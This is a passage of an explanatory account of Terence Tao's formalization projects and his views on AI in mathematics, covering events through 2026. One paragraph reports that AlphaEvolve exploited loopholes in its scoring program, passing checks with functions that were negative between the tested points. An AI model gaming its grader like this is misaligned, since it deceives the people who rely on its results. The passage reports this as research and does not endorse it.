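Johan Commelin, who directs Mathlib, doubted that the experience would carry over to other projects. He wrote that Tao had found so many helpers because of the project's "high-profile nature". He added that young mathematicians get little credit for formalizing when they apply for academic jobs. Tao replied that he would gladly mention contributions in letters of reference, but this would help only the people he wrote for, and it did not answer the point about fame. A better answer came later, when other large formalization efforts adopted the way of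 organizing work developed in Tao's next project. One of them was Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem, though Buzzard is also well known.

The choice of theorem also helped, because the proof already existed and Mathlib had most of the definitions. Tao (2023) acknowledged that the proof was short and elementary enough for him to write most of the blueprint in advance, and that a larger project would need a significant group of people to write the blueprint.

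### The Equational Theories Project

On 25 September 2024 Tao announced a project to find out which laws of magmas imply which others. Nobody knew the answers beforehand. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two members into one, with no other requirements. A law is an equation that holds for all members, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x or the associative law x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z.

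Tao limited the project to laws that use ◇ at most four times, counting both sides. Hartnett uses it four times, and the commutative law uses it twice. Laws that differ only in the names of the variables or in which side comes first count as one. This leaves 4,694 laws, and each might imply any of the others, so there were 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Tao (2024) left out combinations of several laws to keep the pilot project simple.

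A single example can settle a question in the negative. Take the set {0, 1} and let x ◇ y be the logical operation NAND, which gives 0 if x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The order of x and y makes no difference, so NAND is commutative. But

(0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1,

so it is not associative. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law. To show that an implication does hold, you need a proof. For instance, the law x ◇ x = y ◇ z makes every product equal to x ◇ x, so all products are equal, and x ◇ y = z ◇ w follows.

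No general method can decide all such questions, but most of these were easy. Volunteers tried every magma with up to four members, about 4.3 billion multiplication tables, and 524 of these magmas were enough to refute 96.3% of the false implications. For the true ones they mainly used automated theorem provers, older programs that search for proofs by fixed logical rules. Because A implies C whenever A implies B and B implies C, only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof.

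More than 99% of the questions were settled within days. The number still open fell to 238 within a month, 138 by late November, about 30 at the new year and four by the end of March 2025. Many volunteers gradually left as the number fell. The hardest case took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The project reached its main goal on 14 April 2025. By then, a team of more than fifty people had also settled nearly all the same questions for finite magmas, but one, together with its mirror image, was still open when they wrote up the results that December.

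Lean checked a set of proofs and counterexamples that imply all the other answers, but ordinary programs outside Lean derived those answers. Bolan and colleagues also report that large language models were of little use except for writing code for the project's websites and completing routine lines of Lean. Tao had been promoting a combination of people, language models and proof assistants, so the project supports only part of his idea.

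The mathematician John Baez said the project seemed to him "a colossal waste of time", though he added that he felt the same about college football. Buzzard found the social experiment fascinating and the mathematics boring. Tao wanted to map the laws as a whole, which might reveal things that nobody would notice by studying them one at a time. The project unexpectedly produced "magma cohomology". Cohomology of groups is a well-developed theory about how to build larger groups out of smaller ones. Some volunteers needed larger magmas that would still satisfy one law but violate another, so they worked out a similar theory for magmas. Tao asked Baez, an expert on cohomology, whether he had seen it before, and he had not. The new theory partly answers Baez's criticism, but its novelty does not show whether it will be useful elsewhere.

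Bolan and colleagues attribute the project's success to features including a clear goal, independent parts, questions at every level of difficulty, and little need for advanced knowledge. Few research problems have all of these. In most, the hard part is working out how to divide the problem, which neither this project nor the PFR project tested. The two projects do show that a large group of strangers can reliably solve a problem once it has been divided.

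The number theorist Michael Harris has questioned whether mathematicians should want to work like this. In *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner, he conceded that Tao makes "a pretty good case" but objected to the term "project manager", which Tao uses for the person who divides up the work. Harris thought the term imported the habits of corporate management, and he recalled that Gaspard de Prony, who directed a French project to calculate mathematical tables, praised his least intelligent workers for making the fewest errors. He also criticized Tao for saying little about the industry that drives AI or about its energy use. The comparison with de Prony's workers seems unfair to the Equational Theories Project, where many participants chose their own methods and started investigations without asking anyone. It fits the PFR project better, since Tao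 had divided up the proof in advance. But those volunteers worked for pleasure, and Harris is concerned about what happens when such work becomes normal employment.

### AlphaEvolve

In January 2025 Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano began working with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Wagner of Google DeepMind on AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for mathematical objects such as sets of points or functions. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs. A language model writes variations on them, a scoring program runs and grades each one, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Usually the programs search for the object, with a time limit of, say, 100 seconds, rather than describe it directly. The language model is slow, but each search program it writes can test millions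 of candidates.

The team tried 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two for each, often outside its own fields. Because the paper includes the failures, these proportions are more informative than a list of successes would be, but the team chose the problems, mostly ones that suited the system.

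One was a finite version of the Kakeya problem. Take a grid of p × p × p points, where p is prime and the coordinates wrap round at the edges, and look for a small set that contains a line in every direction. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with at most

(2p³ + 7p² − 1)/8

points. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125. The formula agrees with the earlier record in its two largest terms, so the improvement is tiny. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved formulas for the sizes of such sets, and a third, AlphaProof, turned one of the proofs into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the authors checked it by hand.

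On a related problem, AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on what people told it. In one two-dimensional case, mathematicians already knew how to leave about q^(3/2) of the q² points out of the set. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q, far fewer when q is large. When the team told it that the better figure was possible, but not how to achieve it, AlphaEvolve found several ways to do so. For a three-dimensional version, it produced a complicated construction, which the team simplified by hand into a better one, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

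AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes. For example, if the scoring program tested at only a limited number of points whether a function was positive, the system might find a function that was negative between them. The authors always got much better results when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt. They concluded that AlphaEvolve was good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new idea.

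### The paper on Lebesgue constants

Tao's account of a March 2026 paper shows more precisely what AI contributed to a proof. The paper concerns interpolation, which means drawing a polynomial curve through n given points. Small errors in the heights of the points can cause much larger errors in the curve between them. The Lebesgue constant of an interval is the largest factor by which such errors can grow there. Paul Erdős had proved that on the interval from −1 to 1, this factor is at least (2/π) log n minus some constant, however the points are spaced. He and Pál Turán asked whether some spacing could get below this bound on a shorter part of the interval. In 1993 Erdős wrote that it probably could not, but that "we are very far from being able to prove this." *Local Bernstein theory, and lower bounds for Lebesgue constants* (Tao, 2026) proved that it could not.

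He also wanted a bound on the average factor, and this took him longer. In a post with the same title on his blog, *What's new* (2026), he explains that he first reduced the question to a simpler one. Let P be a sum of waves with frequencies up to n, and suppose it crosses zero at 2n points x₁, x₂ and so on in one period. He needed to show that

∫|P(x)| dx × Σ 1/|P′(xₖ)| ≥ 8,

where the integral runs from 0 to 2π. AlphaEvolve's numerical tests suggested that this was true, but gave no direct clue to a proof. Tao then decided to bound the two factors separately. After shifting and rescaling, P(x) = cos nx + Q(x), where Q contains only frequencies below n, and he conjectured that the integral is always at least 4. He couldn't prove it, so he gave it to ChatGPT Pro, which produced a proof.

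The idea is to compare P with a square wave s(x), which is 1 where cos nx is positive and −1 where it is negative. Since s is never larger than 1 in size, ∫|P| is at least ∫P·s. The square wave is itself a sum of waves:

s(x) = (4/π)(cos nx − ⅓ cos 3nx + ⅕ cos 5nx − …).

The product of two waves of different frequencies integrates to zero over a full period. Q has no frequency in common with s, so it contributes nothing, which leaves (4/π)∫cos² nx dx = (4/π) × π = 4. Mathematicians call this a duality argument because it bounds one function by testing it against another.

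The argument is short and uses standard tools from harmonic analysis, the subject of Tao's doctorate. ChatGPT Pro had identified the question as a known type of problem, which Tao had not done. Tao had found the simpler problem, split it in two and guessed the right bound. He then proved with pen and paper that the other factor is at least 2, and worked back to the original question. He thought AI might have managed those steps too, but he did not need it for them.

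## His public roles and statements on AI

Tao was advising the US government on AI several months before he began learning Lean. According to a speaker biography from OpenAI (2026), he began serving in 2021 on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advises the White House. In May 2023 he and the physicist Laura Greene became co-leads of PCAST's new working group on generative AI.

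### The PCAST working group

The group's first subject was deception, and all five questions in PCAST's request for public comments that May concerned fake or manipulative material. PCAST asked, for example, how anyone could be certain that a recording came from its claimed source and how to keep AI-generated noise from drowning out what citizens tell their representatives.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that changed the task. It asked PCAST for a report on AI in scientific research, and left national security, education and the labour market to other bodies. The group's report, *Supercharging Research*, came before the full council on 23 April 2024. According to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), Greene presented the five recommendations:

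- share basic AI resources widely, starting with full funding for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power
- give approved researchers secure access to more federal data
- support AI research that brings together universities, companies, national laboratories and federal agencies
- adopt principles of responsible use at every stage of research, and require applicants for grants to assess the risks of the AI they plan to use
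- encourage new ways of fitting AI into scientific work.

These were the conclusions of nine people, including executives from the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, so they are weak evidence of what Tao thought. At the meeting he presented the group's examples of AI in science, from drug discovery to weather forecasting. His answers to questions probably reflect his own views better. When a co-chair, Frances Arnold, said that scientists still need to interrogate a model and understand what it is doing, he agreed, and said they should pair AI with rigorous ways of checking its output, such as formal verification in mathematics. He also hoped that AI would let amateurs contribute to science, as he was already seeing in his own field.

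The co-leads emphasized different points about new materials. Tao had told the council that AI had predicted millions of stable new materials. Greene said that nobody in her field, which studies materials with strongly interacting electrons, believed Google DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new materials. Tao added that laboratory experiments are the final test.

### IPAM and the suspended grants

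In July 2025 Tao became director of special projects at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM), a UCLA institute that brings mathematicians together with other scientists. At the end of that month the National Science Foundation suspended its grants to UCLA, after the government accused the university of tolerating antisemitism. The suspension cut off Tao's research grant and IPAM's main source of funding. In August a federal judge ordered the foundation to restore the grants. Tao had rarely commented on politics, but he publicly criticized the suspension and helped IPAM appeal to private donors.

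### Judging the models, 2023 to March 2026

Tao has often compared AI models to students. In a panel discussion that OpenAI posted in October 2023, he likened GPT-4 to a "nervous undergraduate" who makes superficial guesses. According to OpenAI's summary (2024), he also found it useful for writing code, organizing bibliographies and suggesting ideas when he was stuck. In September 2024 he tried o1, a new OpenAI model that worked through a problem at length before answering, and wrote that using it on hard problems was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student."

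By early 2026 companies were testing their models on real research questions. In February, Quanta Magazine reported, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to get AI to solve ten such questions. At a conference at IPAM in March, Tao said that AI was "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because it now "saves more time than it wastes." *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), an article for OpenAI's own forum, took its headline from these remarks, but the remarks were more guarded. Tao valued the models for searching the literature, making plots and testing "crazier things" with little effort. He did not consider them peers or a good source of deep original ideas, and he warned that a polished argument could hide a weak step.

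He set out his position more fully that month in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026), written with Tanya Klowden, who studies art. They argued that AI separates a finished product from the thinking once needed to make it. Experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", a sense of whether it has a clear strategy and explains why the result is true. A model trained only to be formally correct might write "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader very little. They feared a flood of papers whose results are new and correct but give neither writers nor readers any intuition.

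Their practical advice adapted two terms from computer security, with a "blue team" that creates new work and a "red team" that tests it. They considered AI fairly safe for testing, but would let it create only as much as people or proof assistants could check. They wrote that strict regulation would now fall mainly on good uses such as scientific research, but also doubted that leaving the industry alone would work. They wanted governments to invest in large public models so that access would not depend on a few companies.

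Klowden and Tao wrote in the paper that deep mathematical conjectures were still out of reach of a completely autonomous AI, a claim that quickly became outdated.

### The lecture in Philadelphia

Four months later, on 24 July 2026, Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, with a counterexample short enough for a tweet, and ChatGPT had recently solved two other major problems. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* describes the lecture as graver than anything Tao had said on the subject before.

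He asked the audience to assume that AI would soon succeed at a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and to consider what they would then want from mathematics. He then divided problem solving into stages, which the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) summarizes. First, somebody must produce a proof and verify it, and AI does both quite well. People must then evaluate and explain the proof. Next, other mathematicians must value the result enough to use it. In the last stage, which he called canonicalization, the result enters the textbooks.

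Most of the benefit to outsiders comes at that last stage, because engineers and physicists look things up in textbooks rather than the latest journals. Tao pointed out that AI also depends on textbooks, since models learnt from theories that people had spent centuries putting in order. A 100,000-line proof that nobody understands could therefore be correct and still stall at the second stage. He urged mathematicians to describe how they reached a result, including what failed, and to make their own rules for AI instead of letting outsiders do it.

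Tao compared the situation with the crisis around 1900, when paradoxes in the foundations of mathematics forced mathematicians to state their axioms. He expected mathematics to come out healthier this time too. However, the earlier crisis arose inside mathematics and mathematicians could settle it themselves, while companies with their own aims are driving this one.

Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, saw the Jacobian counterexample as good news. Several leading mathematicians had gathered on a blog to work out why the conjecture was false, and found the answer fascinating. Michael Harris, who had earlier objected to Tao's talk of "project managers", agreed that this was the time to ask why people do mathematics, but he wanted mathematicians to resist AI collectively. Emily Riehl observed that access to the best models went mainly to well-connected mathematicians,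 most of them men. Tao's work with Google DeepMind is an example of that access, though she was not singling him out.

### Navier–Stokes and the declaration

A dispute over credit was already under way that August. OpenAI had released ten AI-generated results and said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American, for its article *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that a proof about packing balls in high dimensions included an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, presented as if it were new. OpenAI corrected its announcement, promised small updates to the paper and said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

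On 3 September Tao explained how a solution by AI could damage a field, using the Navier–Stokes problem as his example. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, and a proof either way would hardly change what they do. The problem was valuable mostly for the ideas that people would need to solve it. Until recently, Tao had thought AI might help both to solve it and to prepare the next round of progress. He now saw a growing chance that a solution generated mainly by AI would come in a form that spoiled the problem as a source of further advances.

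On 7 September Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that smooth outside forces can cause blowup in three related fluid equations. They built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa and used AI heavily. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, a post on his blog What's new, Tao welcomed the result as a breakthrough and wrote that people now widely expected the same for Navier–Stokes.

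The next day, OpenAI announced exactly that. About 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had found a computer-checked proof that a smooth force can make a smooth three-dimensional flow blow up. The official statement of the Millennium Prize problem allows such a force, so the proof solved the problem.

"Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports both accounts of who deserves credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to settle the dispute, which does not affect the proof.

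Three days after the announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration. Introducing it on his blog, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that they had not consulted more widely, but said the matter was too urgent to wait. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Mathematics aims at understanding, and famous problems are landmarks for measuring it.
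2. Solving one used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people could not do it otherwise. Others then spent years simplifying the proof and connecting it to earlier ideas, until students could learn it.
3. AI can now supply the answer without this process. AI companies want answers, because they use hard problems as benchmarks, so their goals and those of mathematicians no longer match.
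4. Mass-produced answers could therefore "destroy fertile ground". They use up problems that would have trained students and led to ideas, and hurried announcements leave no time to write the work up properly or credit earlier authors.
5. Other professions face the same danger wherever years of training produce understanding as well as a product.

The third step is persuasive, and the complaints about the August results support what the signatories say about credit. The fourth is a prediction, and the Jacobian counterexample counts against it, since mathematicians quickly found the ideas behind that result. But that counterexample fitted in a tweet, and a proof of many thousands of lines is a harder test. The medallists also acknowledged that AI could speed up genuine understanding. They proposed no ban or specific rules, and wrote that the outcome would depend largely on the people who control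 the technology.

### Abundance and digestion

An advisory group of mathematicians proposed rules on 29 September. It opposed testing hard problems on internal models that outsiders cannot use, and asked laboratories to disclose their prompts, computing costs and failures. On 6 October, OpenAI released over 700 manuscripts. In *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) says that an internal model had tried about 4,000 problems and that the release covered 372 groups of results. OpenAI said it had taken the group's advice into account.

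The Association for Human Mathematics, founded a month earlier, disagreed. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog as a guest contribution. Yicai claimed in its headline that Tao criticized OpenAI by name, but he wrote only a short note introducing the statement. He later posted a guest essay with a very different outlook, so posting a text on his blog does not show that he agrees with all of it.

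According to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026), Tao said the release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects and warned that people might stop sharing the problems they hope to work on. This would weaken the open collaboration he had promoted since the Polymath Project.

That month, in a talk called "Math 2.0", Tao described a move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance. He had used the idea earlier in the year. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he compared mathematics with genetics, where data were once hard to get and sequencing machines now produce them in huge quantities. In Patel's interview *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, Tao said that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, so that the bottleneck was now checking and judging them.

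Tao's example in the interview was an old rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, associated with the astronomer Johann Bode. It fitted the known planets, and later Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, and people took it for a law of nature until Neptune was found far from where the rule predicted. In mathematics, Lean can be used to catch a false proof, but not to decide whether a true theorem is worth knowing. Tao thinks that often becomes clear only with time, because the value of an idea depends on what others later do with it.

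He applied this standard on 20 November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), where he listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were. The first was a human-readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force.

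The corresponding proof for Navier–Stokes came second. Its strategy is clear, though the write-up still needed work. A computer finds a flow that repeatedly turns into a very nearly exact smaller copy of itself, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists nearby.

The last was Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a large family of similar functions. An internal AI model had generated an enormous proof in Lean, with no version for human readers. Tao reported that, from a first look, the proof seemed to use the full strength of the Langlands program, a set of deep connections between number theory and other fields.

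Tao placed the Riemann hypothesis last of the three, although most mathematicians consider it the most prized. The ranking does not reflect how certain the proofs are, since all three exist in Lean. He did not object to the use of an internal model, which the advisory group had opposed in September. He noted that "at least we have a human author to communicate with".

### Calegari's reply

The essay with a different outlook was *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, by the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026). He found "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's papers, but also atrocious writing, poor attribution and some errors. He objected, however, to the pessimistic reaction to them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who had signed the declaration, had written that OpenAI claimed to have proved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Calegari answered that such problems only mark where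 understanding currently stops. He compared saying that solving them finishes a subject to saying that the periodic table solved chemistry.

In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat before the proof was complete. Many mathematicians then left the field, although rich questions remained, such as why the Monster, the largest of the exceptional groups, exists at all. Calegari concluded from this precedent that universities should hire and reward people who rework such proofs and look for what lies beyond them. But the same history supports the medallists' view, because interest faded once the famous problem was gone, even though people had solved it slowly and by hand.

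Calegari is more convincing when he argues that mathematicians should act on how they hire, publish and teach, because they have far more control over these than over companies worth trillions of dollars. Tao had made a similar point in Philadelphia.

### Whether his view changed

A few months before the declaration, Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, reports that on 9 September Tao looked back on "that infamous advertisement" with mixed feelings. He wrote that the situation had become much worse, and that companies were concentrating more and more on a race to build "extremely powerful, autonomous AI technologies", whether or not society would benefit.

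Howlett describes Tao's views as having moved towards greater concern, but the technology changed more than his standards did. In March Tao was judging assistants that could search the literature and run routine calculations, and by September he was judging systems that had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He and Klowden had already written about proofs without insight, unclear credit and reckless competition before any of the summer's results.

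He does seem to have changed his mind about whether mathematics is a safe place to experiment with AI. In March Klowden and Tao recommended it for experiments without "an ethical or existential risk to the individual or broader society", which is hard to reconcile with his later warnings about students, credit and junior researchers' projects. Mathematics had looked safe partly because proofs are easy to check, which is also why companies chose it as a benchmark.

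### Catastrophic risk

Tao has spoken only briefly about catastrophic risk from AI. When asked on the 2023 panel about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in people's interests, he favoured keeping humans in charge of decisions over automating all of them. The medallists use "misalignment" in a different sense, to refer to the goals of companies rather than those of AI systems.

Klowden and Tao go further, writing that it is "all too easy to see" how AI could grow into "a species-wide existential threat". In the same passage they discuss lost jobs and who profits, but they give no probability and don't explain how extinction would happen. Elsewhere they consider a future in which people leave all intellectual work to machines. Human abilities might then decline until nobody could monitor, control or understand the AI systems running civilization. They also compare AI with early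 aviation, which killed many people before training and regulation made it safe.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, announced at the Philadelphia congress that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He also wrote a taxonomy of the ways AI might cause human extinction.
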